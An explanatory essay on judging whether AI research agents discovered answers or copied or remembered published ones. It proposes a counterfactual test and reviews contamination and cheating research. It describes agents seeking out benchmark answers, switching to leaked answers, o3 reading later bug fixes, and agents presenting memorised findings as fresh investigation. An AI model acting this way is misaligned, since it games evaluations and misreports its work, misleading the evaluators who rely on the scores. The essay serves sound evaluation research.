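# Would the Method Have Worked if the Answer Had Never Been Published? A Test for AI Agents' Solutions to Research Tasks

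## What the test asks of a correct answer

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it search the web and write and run code. It reads the results and chooses its next step. Developers increasingly give agents a research question and some computing time, with few instructions about which experiments to run. To measure how well an agent does this, an evaluator needs a question open enough that the agent has to plan an investigation, and must already know the right conclusion.

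A rediscovery task withholds a published study's findings and checks whether an agent reaches them. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 such tasks, built from papers about the behaviour of language models that had appeared at leading machine-learning conferences. One comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a study of how models handle long inputs. The agent gets the research question, which is how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in its input. It does not see the experimental design or the study's conclusion that models do best when the relevant document comes first or last and worst when it is in the middle. The agent designs and runs its own experiments and writes up what it found. A grading model then breaks the write-up into single claims and checks them against the published ones.

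Evaluators work from published, peer-reviewed findings because these supply a known answer to compare with the agent's. New findings are harder to check, and Wang, Bai and colleagues point out that doing so can take laboratory work or a large study with human experts. They also consider the easier substitutes, letting a language model grade the agent's paper or reducing the research to one number on a leaderboard, too coarse.

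The paper containing the answer is also on the internet. An agent that reports the U-shape may have discovered it by experiment, or may have read the paper during the run or in training, and it would receive the same marks either way. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for research agents in general, a good score establishes that a result is useful but leaves open whether the agent's own research produced it.

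The counterfactual availability test puts one question to a correct answer: would the method that reached it still have reached it if nobody had ever published that answer? The name is descriptive. It is not an established term, and the thinking behind it comes from work on benchmark contamination, agent evaluation, rediscovery and causation. "That answer" means the specific answer, the finding the task asks for. General methods and background facts stay available in the imagined world, because real researchers have them too. (What else must disappear along with the answer, such as summaries of it, is a matter for the formal version of the test.)

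### Four runs at one question

In an invented example, a language model that anyone can download adds small numbers correctly unless the sentence mentions a month. Given "In March Ana bought 21 apples and 34 pears", it counts 58 pieces of fruit instead of 55. A paper has already traced the error to a few of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. These heads turn the month's name into its number, and the model adds that number to the sum. Four agents asked to explain the error all give the paper's explanation and get full marks.

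In run A, the agent searches for the symptom, finds the paper and copies its finding. Without the paper, the search would find nothing and the agent would have no answer to report, so the run fails the test.

Run B also reads papers, but different ones. From them it learns activation patching, a general technique in which a researcher replaces one component's output with the output it had on a different input and checks whether the model's answer changes. Run B applies the technique to one head after another until the extra 3 disappears. This would have worked even if nobody had published the explanation, so run B passes.

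Evaluators have good reason to allow this kind of reading. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests agents on biomedical studies, restricts literature search by date instead of removing it, because agents need earlier work for things like variable definitions and the conventions of a field. *Glasseek* (2026) makes a similar distinction in describing a search agent that opened a PDF with the stated goal of finding the ground-truth answer to its question. The problem was that goal, since reading research papers is otherwise fine.

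In run C, the agent tries all twelve months, notices that the error always equals the month's number, traces the effect to the right heads, and writes down its conclusion before opening the paper to compare. Without the paper, it would have reached the same answer but couldn't have confirmed it against the published one. Run C therefore passes the test, provided that the comparison came last and changed nothing.

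In run D, the agent never opens the paper, but its underlying model was trained on it. The agent remembers which heads matter, patches them, gets the expected effect and writes up the work as an investigation. The experiments are real, and the conclusion follows from them. But the agent chose those experiments from its memory of the paper, which it wouldn't have had if the paper had never been published. Run D therefore fails the test, although its log looks cleaner than run C's.

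### Two routes for a leak

An agent can get a published answer by searching during the run, as in run A, or from training before the run, as in run D. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark in which models try to recover a paper's idea from the earlier works in its bibliography, calls these prompt-time and parametric leakage. (A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts.) The benchmark hides the paper and allows only references from before a cutoff date, which prevents the model from finding the answer through search but doesn't remove anything it already learned in training.

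Leakage by search is usually called search-time contamination, a term that comes from Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran search agents on three question-and-answer benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved copies of the benchmark, including the correct answers, from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. One agent had already worked out its own answer but switched to the benchmark's answer when it saw that the two differed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, observed the same switch on medical questions. Han and colleagues meant material that derives from the test itself. In a rediscovery task, the evaluator makes the test from a published paper, so the term has to cover anything that gives the answer away and that the agent's search returns during the evaluation.

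Leakage through training is harder to see. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested search agents without their tools, and the best agent still answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a demanding test of web research, within four attempts. When the agents had a search tool, more than half of their queries came from their own guesses rather than from anything they had retrieved. So they were often searching to confirm a guess, as happened on a larger scale in run D. Some of those guesses may not come from leakage, because a model with broad knowledge can guess well at a question it has never seen. But on 335 new questions that depended on facts less than 90 days old, every agent scored below 2% without tools.

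The closest real counterpart to run D is in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six published problems. In each, the agent had to work out what the parts of a known circuit do. A circuit is a small set of components that together perform one task. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, and its results looked competitive with the human experts'. The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the circuit, without running any experiments, and it listed the components by layer and number along with their published roles. It had not mentioned this during the investigation. Most of its explanations did not use the original paper's vocabulary,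 so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that it already knew the published answer.

But the agent probably did not rely on memory alone. Haklay and colleagues also mixed random noise into the experimental results before the agent saw them. Accuracy fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, which should not happen if an agent is only reciting. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the agent relied on memory or that it could still detect the pattern through the noise. The real agent falls somewhere between run C and run D, which its correct answers alone could not have shown.

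### Dependence on the answer and breaking the rules

Evaluators already have terms for some of this. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman wrote for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, that a model cheats on an evaluation when it exploits "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" and solves the task in a way that undermines the validity of the result. They divide cheating into grader gaming, where the model fools the scoring system, and solution contamination, where it gets information that improperly reveals the solution.

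Solution contamination is the part that matters for rediscovery tasks. CAISI considers the information improper because it goes beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the realistic setting that the evaluation imitates. In one of CAISI's cases, OpenAI's model o3 was tested on a benchmark of real software bugs that programmers had fixed long ago. It downloaded the latest version of the code and read how the problem had been fixed. A programmer facing a new bug could not do that, because no fix would exist yet.

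The phrase about the realistic setting already contains much of the counterfactual idea. But CAISI treats contamination of the training data as separate from solution contamination, so run D falls outside the definition. The verdict also depends on what the evaluator meant to measure. If the aim was to see how well agents find existing explanations, run A did what it should. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, acknowledges this in its *Background* to the same work. Whether a run counts as cheating in CAISI's sense depends on the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no rule or didn't understand what the evaluator wanted.

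The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead counts an action as cheating if it is "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" and serves as a shortcut or workaround. This definition, from its July 2026 post *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, can cover actions that aren't deceitful. By this definition, every model that AISI checked on its cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat. The definition suits those tasks because each has a stated scope and rules, so a monitor can check individual actions against them.

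Whether a method depended on the published answer is a separate question from whether the agent broke a rule. If the evaluator in the invented example allowed web search but forbade the agents to open the paper, run C would break a rule but pass the counterfactual availability test, while run D would break no rule and fail it. If the evaluator forgot to mention the paper, run A would arguably be within the rules, even though its explanation came entirely from the paper. An evaluator may well want to mark run C down for disobedience, and a rule-based definition is the right tool for that, but it doesn't help decide whether the agent in run C can do research.

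The audit that Ning and colleagues propose is probably the method most similar to this test. They give fresh copies of an agent the same starting information and every web page that the original run read, but withhold the results of the original run's experiments. If a copy still reaches the same score, they reject the claim of discovery. The audit uses numerical scores, so it would need some adapting to apply to an explanation. It would reject run A, whose copies can read the same paper, and most likely run D, whose copies have the same memory. It would also reject run C, because the copies receive the paper that run C opened at the end, and that seems too harsh. The counterfactual availability test instead withholds the published answer and lets the agent run experiments.

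### Questions nobody has answered

Looking up an answer is often sensible. In the first months of AI work on the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, about 100 of them were reclassified as solved. Scientific American reported that most of the help was an enhanced form of literature search, though models also combined known theorems into new solutions, and in at least two cases a model built an original proof with little human input. All of this is useful to mathematicians. But someone deciding whether to give a model a problem with no published solution learns very little from the searches.

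Decisions like that one are the reason to evaluate research agents, and they are harder to make where nobody can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes such a field. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers most need to know whether a model will take a harmful action once in use, but they can't get that feedback, so they have to reason from proxies, such as tests on weaker and safer models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), whose agents worked on ten measurable faults, warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. If an agent had earned its users' trust on rediscovery tasks by run A's method or run D's, it would have no answer to copy or remember in a field like this, and its users might not notice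 if its answers were wrong.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents in something close to that situation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, so the findings were neither on the web nor in any training data. They gave each question to an agent with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who had written the two papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. Two papers are too few to yield a success rate, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. Still, no agent in that study could have earned a good mark the way runs A and D did.

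## Deciding what "never published" removes

The two papers in that study really were unpublished, so nobody had to imagine a world without them. When an answer has been published, an evaluator has to imagine that world, and the phrase "if nobody had ever published that answer" doesn't specify how much to remove from it. One evaluator might remove a single paper, and another might remove everything written in the three years since. They could then read the same run and reach opposite verdicts.

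### What counts as the answer

The most obvious thing an agent could take from the month paper in the invented example is its explanation of the error. The agent could also take a single detail, such as the fact that heads 4 and 9 in layer 14 are responsible, or the experimental design. Suppose the design was to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the month and patch between the two.

If the task asks for the mechanism, "never published" removes the conclusion. It also removes the detail of which heads are involved, because finding them was most of the work, and an agent that knows which ones to patch can soon see what they do. It is harder to decide what to remove from the design. Activation patching stays because it comes from earlier papers. The sentence pairs were new in this paper, so strictly they should be removed too, although an agent that borrowed them and did everything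 else would have done most of the research itself. Evaluators will disagree about how much that borrowing matters, but they can at least decide before they read any runs, since afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever rule gives the verdict they expect.

How closely the result in the imagined world has to match the actual one also matters. Philosophers have the same problem with events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a proposal to treat events as "fragile", so that a death at a different time or in a different manner would be a different death. On that view, if a full stomach makes a poison work more slowly, the victim's dinner is a cause of his death. An evaluator who demanded the same list of heads in the same words would make a similar mistake, because almost any run that had seen the paper would then depend on it.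 Even run C would, if the agent had tidied up its terminology after the comparison. A fair evaluator would hold the imagined result to the same standard the grader applied to the actual answer.

### Copies, summaries and the task itself

The removal set is everything absent from the imagined world: the answer, its copies, and anything else that exists only because someone published the answer. That includes the paper's code and any later papers that repeat the finding in their introductions. Removing the paper achieves little if a blog post still summarises it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when the philosopher David Lewis imagined a cause absent, he wanted it "completely and cleanly excised from history".

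Nobody can remove every copy of an answer from the web, so evaluators approximate. The narrow approach is to block a list of pages that state the answer. Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, and accuracy dropped by about 15% on the questions whose answers their agents had found there. Across whole benchmarks, accuracy dropped much less, and far less than it did when search was switched off. Papers, blogs and mirror sites probably held more of the same material.

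Restricting an agent's sources can also work for one task and fail for another. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, a research agent that appears to search curated sources, such as the medical database PubMed, instead of the open web. They found no leaked answers among its sources on 100 questions from a medical licensing exam, but the leakage rate was 78% on a benchmark whose questions come from PubMed abstracts.

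So removing only a narrow set wrongly leaves in whatever nobody thought to list, along with pages that reveal the answer without stating it. For example, the title of a follow-up paper, "Month heads in larger models", would give an agent a good part of the explanation.

The wide approach is to remove everything after the publication date. Han and colleagues tried this as well, limiting search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores fell on two of their three benchmarks, which suggests that later pages had helped. A date cutoff removes copies of the answer that nobody listed, but it also removes much unrelated material. In the month example, it would remove bug fixes to the patching software and an unrelated paper on how models represent numbers, both of which a researcher in the imagined world would have. If the month paper is three years old, run B might fail because it lacks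 a newer technique that didn't depend on that paper.

Date filters also let through a lot of later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and searched for each one with a filter set to the day the question opened. For 41% of the questions on Google, and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page directly revealed the outcome. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article had nothing recent in its text, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a December 2023 launch. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023.

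The fourth kind of leak was an omission. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer there hadn't been one by 2024. Similarly, if a later survey of unexplained arithmetic errors leaves out the month error, a research agent could infer that somebody has explained it.

These leaks made a model's forecasts more accurate. El Lahib and colleagues gave the model different sets of the retrieved pages and measured the average squared error of its forecasts. The error was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that leaked strongly. Always forecasting 50% gives an error of 0.25.

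If the removal set is too narrow, the evaluator risks a false pass, clearing a solution that rested on lookup because another copy was still there to look up. If it is too wide, the risk is a false fail, which condemns legitimate work. The definition picks out something between the two, namely material that is both later than the answer and traceable to it. A date cutoff with the unrelated later tools put back would come fairly close. (Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, would go further and also remove the lemmas that lead to a result, which is more than "never published" requires.)

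The task text belongs in the set of things to remove, because the evaluator could write it only by knowing the answer, but removing it would remove the task. The question in the *Lost in the Middle* task, for example, already mentions position, and a researcher without the paper would first have had to suspect that position mattered. The evaluator can only try to ask something that a person could have asked before the discovery. "Why does the model add wrongly when the sentence mentions a month?" is fine, since anyone who noticed the error could ask it. "Which heads turn the month into a number?" contains half the explanation, so an agent that answers it has shown only that it can find the rest.

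### What stays the same

Every counterfactual requires a choice about what to hold fixed. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, gives the example of Caesar in command in the Korean War. The war goes very differently depending on whether we hold fixed the weapons of the 1950s or what Caesar knew about warfare. For questions about causes, Lewis keeps history as it was up to the moment of the change, even if the change then requires a small miracle.

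For the month paper, this means the researchers ran their experiments, wrote them up, and lost every copy the day before posting. Nobody else published the finding afterwards. The model still makes the error, and all the earlier literature still exists. Without this policy, someone could argue that nobody published an explanation because there was nothing to find, and then every run would fail.

The agent keeps its tools and its budget. Run A used a few minutes of its budget, so in the imagined world it can use the rest, but no more. If the agent would have needed a month of computing beyond that budget to find the mechanism, it would not have solved this task.

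The imagined model is also the same as the real one, except that it never learned this finding. Run D's memory of the paper belongs to the removal set, like any other copy. Nobody has such a model to run, so evaluators have to find a substitute.

### The method reading and the agent reading

The verdict depends more on whether the evaluator holds the agent's steps fixed than on any of these choices. In the method reading of the test, the evaluator holds them fixed and asks whether they would still have succeeded. The agent reading lets the agent choose other steps once the answer is gone.

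Under the method reading, the description of a step has to include how the agent came to take it. If the evaluator describes run D's main step only as "patch heads 4 and 9 in layer 14", the step works whether or not anyone has published anything, because those are the right heads. Run A would pass by the same reasoning, since writing down a true explanation always produces a true explanation. When the description includes how the agent came to take the step, both methods fail, because without the paper run D has nothing to remember and run A has nothing to copy.

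Runs B and C pass on the method reading. They should also pass on the agent reading, barring bad luck on a second attempt, because removing the paper gives the agent no reason to work differently. The two readings can give different results for runs A and D. Run A's copying fails on the method reading. But if the same agent's search had found nothing, it might have learned activation patching and done exactly what run B's agent did, and so passed on the agent reading. Run D's agent might likewise have found the heads by trying them one after another. We can't tell from either run whether the agent would have succeeded, because neither agent had to try.

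Wang and colleagues found a real case in which the readings probably come apart. They gave Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent, 100 questions from the medical licensing exam. For 60 of them it visited a page that contained both the question and its answer. It got 99% right with search and 97% right without. It may well have copied many of those 60 answers, but it hardly needed to. (Switching off search does nothing about memory, and the questions have been public since 2021, so the 97% may include some answers that the model remembered.)

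The method reading is the default because the counterfactual availability test concerns the method. A run that fails under this reading gives no evidence that the agent can investigate, but the agent may still be able to. To find out whether it can, an evaluator needs the agent reading.

### Causes that make no difference

The agent reading is a version of the "but for" test, in which lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Lewis (1973) built a theory on this idea in *Causation*. He defined one event as causally dependent on another if it would not have happened without the other. He held that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not always necessary, because an event might still have occurred without its actual cause, "otherwise caused".

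In the standard example of what philosophers call preemption, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, so the second lowers his gun. If the first had not taken aim, the second would have fired and the dictator would have died anyway. The death does not depend on the first assassin, but he still caused it. Run A has the same structure if its agent could have solved the task unaided. The paper supplied the explanation, and the agent's own ability to investigate was an unused backup, like the second assassin. By a "but for" test, the paper then made no difference, even though every word of the explanation came from it.

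Lewis's first remedy was to trace a chain of dependence from cause to effect. The bullet in mid-air depends on the first assassin, and the death depends on the bullet because the second assassin has already stood down by then. This remedy fails in another well-known example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. The breaking doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in the rock's flight, because Billy's is always just behind and would break the bottle if hers didn't.

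Later theories, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, handle this by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and then removing Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw was the cause. The method reading treats run A in much the same way. It holds fixed the fact that the agent ran no experiments of its own and removes the paper, which leaves no explanation.

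Lewis (in the 2004 paper) adds a stranger case. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. Either order alone would have been enough, but soldiers obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major. An agent could be in the same position. Suppose that in run C it would have abandoned its own conclusion if the paper had disagreed, as one of Han and colleagues' agents did. Then, even though the two conclusions agreed, the agent was in a sense reporting the paper's. Run C still passes because the agent's own result was right, and that seems the correct judgment of its ability to investigate. But passing doesn't show whether the agent would defend a correct finding against a mistaken paper.

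In symmetrical overdetermination, two causes are each sufficient for an effect and neither has a better claim to be the cause. An example would be an agent that completes its experiments, then reads the paper and bases its conclusion equally on both. Lewis thought our judgments about such cases were too unclear to test a theory on, but the evaluator doesn't have to decide which was the cause. The run passes because the experiments would have been enough without the paper.

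### From one run to a success rate

Evaluators also want to know how much an agent's success depends on published answers in general. Let p1 be the agent's success rate when the answer is available, and p0 its success rate when the removal set is taken out. The effect of availability is p1 − p0. If p1 is 0.80 and p0 is 0.50, the effect is 0.30.

That is a share of all attempts, failures included. Someone looking at a success wants to know the chance that it would have been a failure without the answer. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this kind of quantity the probability of necessity: given that the cause and the effect both occurred, how likely is it that the effect would not have occurred without the cause? Under two assumptions it equals

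(p1 − p0) / p1

which here is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. Three in eight of the agent's successes needed the published answer.

The formula comes from counting attempts. Out of 100, 80 succeed with the answer available and 50 succeed without it. If having the answer never turns a success into a failure, those 50 are all among the 80. The other 30 succeed only when the answer is available, and they make up 30/80, or 0.375, of the successes with the answer available.

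The assumption that seeing the answer never hurts is called monotonicity, and a misleading source can violate it. Suppose the month paper numbers the heads from one and the agent's software numbers them from zero. An agent that copies the paper's numbers reports the wrong heads, whereas its own experiments would have given the right ones. Wang and colleagues saw something like this on medical questions. Some leaked pages listed the multiple-choice options in a different order, which misled the agent at first, though it could recover after another turn or two. Looking for the answer can also waste time. On five of their six benchmarks, agents whose searches had turned up traces of the benchmark were slower to reach a correct answer, although harder questions may have led to more searching.

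If having the answer can make an attempt fail, then up to 20 of the 50 attempts that succeed without it might fail with it. If all 20 would, only 30 attempts would succeed either way, and the other 50 of the 80 successes would have needed the answer, a share of 0.625. Tian and Pearl's formula therefore gives the lowest possible value, and the true value is between 0.375 and 0.625.

Agents also choose their words partly at random, so one may solve a task today and fail it tomorrow with nothing changed. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) works out the probability of necessity for such random outcomes. Strict monotonicity then becomes very demanding, because the agent would have to succeed every time with the answer on any task it has some chance of solving alone. A weaker condition is that the answer never lowers the chance of success on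 any task. Under that condition, if the agent's success rate is 0.80 with the answer and 0.50 without it, Watson and Beckers' bounds on the probability of necessity are 0.375 and about 0.55.

The figure's position in that range depends on why the agent fails half the time without the answer. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, the figure is 0.375. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task, and the answer raises that chance to 80%, the figure is 1 − p0, or 0.50, because success with the answer is then unrelated to whether a fresh attempt without it would succeed. Repeating each task several times would show which description is closer.

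The formula also assumes exogeneity, meaning that the answer's availability is unrelated to how likely the agent was to succeed without it. Assigning availability at random ensures this. Comparing runs that happened to find the answer with runs that didn't can be very misleading. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Han and colleagues' agents did no better on questions where they found a leaked copy than on the others. But when the researchers blocked Hugging Face for those same questions, the deep-research agent's accuracy fell. So the copies had been helping, presumably on questions that were harder to begin with.

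Even a properly randomised figure is an average that may not fit the runs an evaluator most wants to judge. Tian and Pearl show this with invented data about a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the formula gives 0.125. But among patients who choose for themselves, only 2 in 1,000 users die, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. Together the two sets of data imply that every user who died would have lived without the drug, because the terminally ill had been avoiding it. Similarly, if an agent looks for the paper mainly when its experiments are failing, the runs in which it opened the paper will have depended on it more than the average suggests.

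The probability of necessity also uses the agent reading, since an agent without the answer can try something else. It is about 0.02 for Gemini's exam questions, although the agent had visited a page with the answer for 60% of them, so it is a poor measure of how often an agent copied.

It also doesn't identify which runs needed the answer. Suppose the agent opened the paper in 40 of its 80 successful runs, and the paper made no difference in the runs where the agent didn't open it. Then all 30 successes that needed the answer must be among those 40. The share of successes that needed the answer is therefore 0.75 among runs that opened the paper and zero among the rest.

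## Reading the record of a run for the point where the answer came in

An agent's run leaves a transcript, which is a log of what the model wrote, the tools it called and what they returned. Because the method reading holds the agent's steps fixed, an evaluator can often apply it to the transcript alone, without running anything again. The procedure has five steps:

1. List everything that reached the agent from outside, in order. Include search results and files as well as the pages it opened.
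2. Find the first item that states the specific answer.
3. Write down the agent's working answer just before that point and just after it.
4. Strike out every step that depends on that item.
5. Check whether the remaining steps still lead to a conclusion the grader would accept.

The agent in run A had no working answer until it opened the month paper, which contained the whole explanation. Striking out the paper and the copying leaves a single search query, so run A fails. The agent in run B read several papers, but none of them explained the month error, so there is nothing to strike out and the run passes. The agent in run C did open the month paper, but it had already written down the mechanism and the heads, and its answer didn't change afterwards. Striking out the paper removes only the comparison, so run C passes too.

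Step 4 takes judgment, because a step can come after the leak without depending on it. Suppose an agent opens the month paper halfway through its work, when it knows that the error equals the month's number but hasn't found the heads. If it had already started patching every head in turn, that experiment still counts. But if it patches only heads 4 and 9 in layer 14 after reading the paper, the experiment has to be excluded, because the agent had no other reason to pick those two. That leaves it with half an explanation. The agent may have been planning to try every head, but under the method reading it gets no credit for an experiment it never ran.

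Step 3 only works if the agent wrote down a provisional answer during the run. Many agents don't write one down until the end, so an evaluator who plans to use this procedure should ask for one at regular intervals.

### Leaks in real transcripts

*Glasseek* includes excerpts from the transcripts of search agents that found benchmark answers on the web. One agent was asked when an African author worked as a probation officer. It guessed that the question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording, and found a dataset record with the answer, 1988–96. Its final answer gave the same dates. The run resembles run A, except that the agent had already found those dates in independent sources. The answer would still be supported without the dataset record, so the run passes, even though the agent was plainly looking for the benchmark.

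In another case, an agent opened a dataset page because it thought the page might contain the answer, then wrote that the entry "directly gives the answer". Unless the agent had found the name earlier in the run, none of its solution remains once that page is struck out.

The agent that queried a PDF for the ground-truth answer was working on a question about a specialty food shop. The query shows that the agent was looking for the evaluator's answer, but its intent matters less for deciding what to strike out. An agent that opened the same paper to learn about search methods and happened to see the answer in a table would have a better excuse, but its answer would depend on the paper just as much. In the food shop run, the answer came in through a search result, which displayed the words "Ground Truth Answer" and the name of the shop before the agent queried the PDF. An evaluator who listed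 only the pages the agent opened would place the leak too late and might credit the agent with work it did after seeing the answer.

A different agent found the published transcript of an earlier agent's attempt at the same question. A leak like that can affect many more steps, because the old transcript contains the searches and evidence that led to the answer. If the second agent repeats those searches, the evaluator has to strike them out along with the answer, even though they make the new transcript look like a proper investigation.

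*Glasseek* also measured how often such leaks occurred. Pattern matching first flagged requests and queries aimed at benchmark sites, and a language model then checked whether the returned content closely matched the question. A run counted as leaked only if both agreed. Across five agents, the leak rate ranged from 2.1% to 11.2%. On its leaked runs, one agent's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 46.5% once filters blocked these sources, while another's fell only from 81.0% to 76.2%. Reading any single transcript would not have revealed that the second agent could mostly do without the leaks.

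### Three grades of leakage

Wang and colleagues searched for leaks more systematically. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose full search record can be inspected, on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks and sorted the leaks into three grades.

The mildest is benchmark metadata leakage, in which a search returns links that point to the benchmark, such as a dataset page with the benchmark's name in its address, but the agent hasn't opened any of them yet. The detector compares each address with a list of patterns, including data-hosting sites, exam-preparation sites and benchmark names. The list also contains the bare words "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about a blood test could presumably trigger the detector.

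In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer. Wang and colleagues detect this by finding the longest run of text that the retrieved content shares with the question and dividing its length by the question's length.

Explicit answer leakage means that the retrieved content contains both the question and the correct answer. Here a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, checks whether the content reproduces long stretches of the question word for word and attaches the correct answer to them. A similar question about a patient of a different age doesn't count, and neither do clinical guidelines from which the agent could work out the answer.

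Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of the explicit leaks that the model flagged on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. On part of a smaller benchmark, Medbullets, they agreed with every flag but found that the model had missed one leak in six. The one-in-six figure is based on at most a dozen leaks, because the model flagged only ten turns in all of Medbullets.

The detector would need a different rule for rediscovery tasks. The evaluator wrote the task after the month paper, so the paper doesn't contain the task's wording, and a judge that requires a word-for-word match to the question would classify run A as legitimate research. The evaluator would have to check whether a page states the specific answer in any form. That is harder to judge, so precision and recall would probably be lower.

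### What happens after a leak

Wang and colleagues also measured what they call prediction shift, a numerical version of step 3. They compared the agent's answer at the turn where a leak occurred with its answer one turn later. Across 39 explicit leaks on MedQA, the share of correct answers rose from 8% to 90%. Across 769 leaks on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it rose from 19% to 79%.

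These jumps probably exaggerate the effect, because a turn with no answer counts as wrong. The 8% doesn't distinguish an agent that was wrong from one that was still reading or had given the right answer earlier without repeating it. The probation-officer run could have counted in these figures as a switch from wrong to right. The same rule may explain why accuracy on MedQA, oddly, fell from 48% to 31% after metadata leaks, the mildest grade. The agent probably went on searching after seeing a list of links and gave no answer on the next turn, rather than forgetting what it knew.

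The other measure follows the agent over the whole run. Medical researchers use survival models to estimate how a treatment changes the rate at which patients die or recover. Wang and colleagues used one, the Cox model, with the agent's first correct answer as the event:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t))

Here h(t) is the chance that the agent reaches a correct answer at turn t, given that it hasn't done so before, and h₀(t) is the same chance when nothing has leaked. Each x stands for one grade of leakage and is 0 until a leak of that grade occurs, then 1 from then on. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the factor by which a leak of that grade multiplies the chance.

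On MedQA, an agent that had seen the answer stated explicitly was about four times as likely to arrive at it on any given turn as one that hadn't (hazard ratio 4.21). The ratios on the other benchmarks ranged from 2.20 to 8.92, although the highest is based on only five leaks and has a 95% confidence interval from 2.46 to 32.35. Seeing the question without its answer did not consistently help, and on MedQA and MedMCQA it was associated with slower progress.

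The Cox model has an advantage over labelling each run as leaked or clean, because a long search has more chances to run into a leak, so the label partly measures how long the agent searched. The model treats a run as clean until the leak happens, and at each turn it compares only runs that haven't yet produced a correct answer. But it can't remove every difference between questions. If easier questions are more often copied onto revision sites, the hazard ratio will still be too high.

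The weaker grades are useful as warnings. On four benchmarks, an agent that had come across the text of the question was between 2.5 and 6.7 times as likely to find the explicit answer on a later turn. An evaluator who can read only some of the transcripts could sensibly start with the ones in which the agent came across the question.

### Why comparing leaked and clean questions misleads

It is tempting to skip the transcripts and compare accuracy on questions with and without a leak. Wang and colleagues' results for MedQA suggest how badly this can go wrong:

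| What the agent's searches turned up | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No trace of the benchmark | 872 | 92.78% |
| Benchmark metadata only | 351 | 88.03% |
| Metadata and question text | 16 | 68.75% |
| Metadata and explicit answer | 23 | 95.65% |
| All three | 11 | 100% |

Accuracy was 88.03% on all the questions with metadata leakage taken together, against 92.78% on the rest. As on GPQA, the gap is more likely to have arisen because harder questions led to longer searches than because contamination made the agent worse. Wang and colleagues' comparison assumes that the two groups are equally difficult, which this result gives good reason to doubt. MedMCQA had the same pattern, but on the other four benchmarks accuracy was higher where metadata had leaked.

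Accuracy was highest, at 95.65%, where an explicit answer appeared. But there were only 23 such questions, and the agent got 22 right, when it would have got about 21 at its accuracy on the clean questions. The evidence is better on MedMCQA, where the agent was right on 97.53% of the 324 questions with metadata and an explicit answer, compared with 84.37% of the 934 with metadata alone.

The paper's headline estimate, that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, has the same weakness. It appears to come from a set of 149 hard biology and chemistry questions, on which the agent scored 24.83% overall and 20.78% where no trace of the benchmark appeared. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149. Even if it got all three right only because of the leak, they would account for just two percentage points. The rest of the gap would have to come from links and question text, which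 had no consistent effect elsewhere, or from a difference in difficulty.

### Reviewing thousands of transcripts

Few evaluators can read every transcript from a large benchmark. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which several language models read the transcripts first. Each model gets the transcript, the score, the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples of what does and doesn't count. It returns a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averaged the models' confidence scores and reported cases with an average of 5 or more. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

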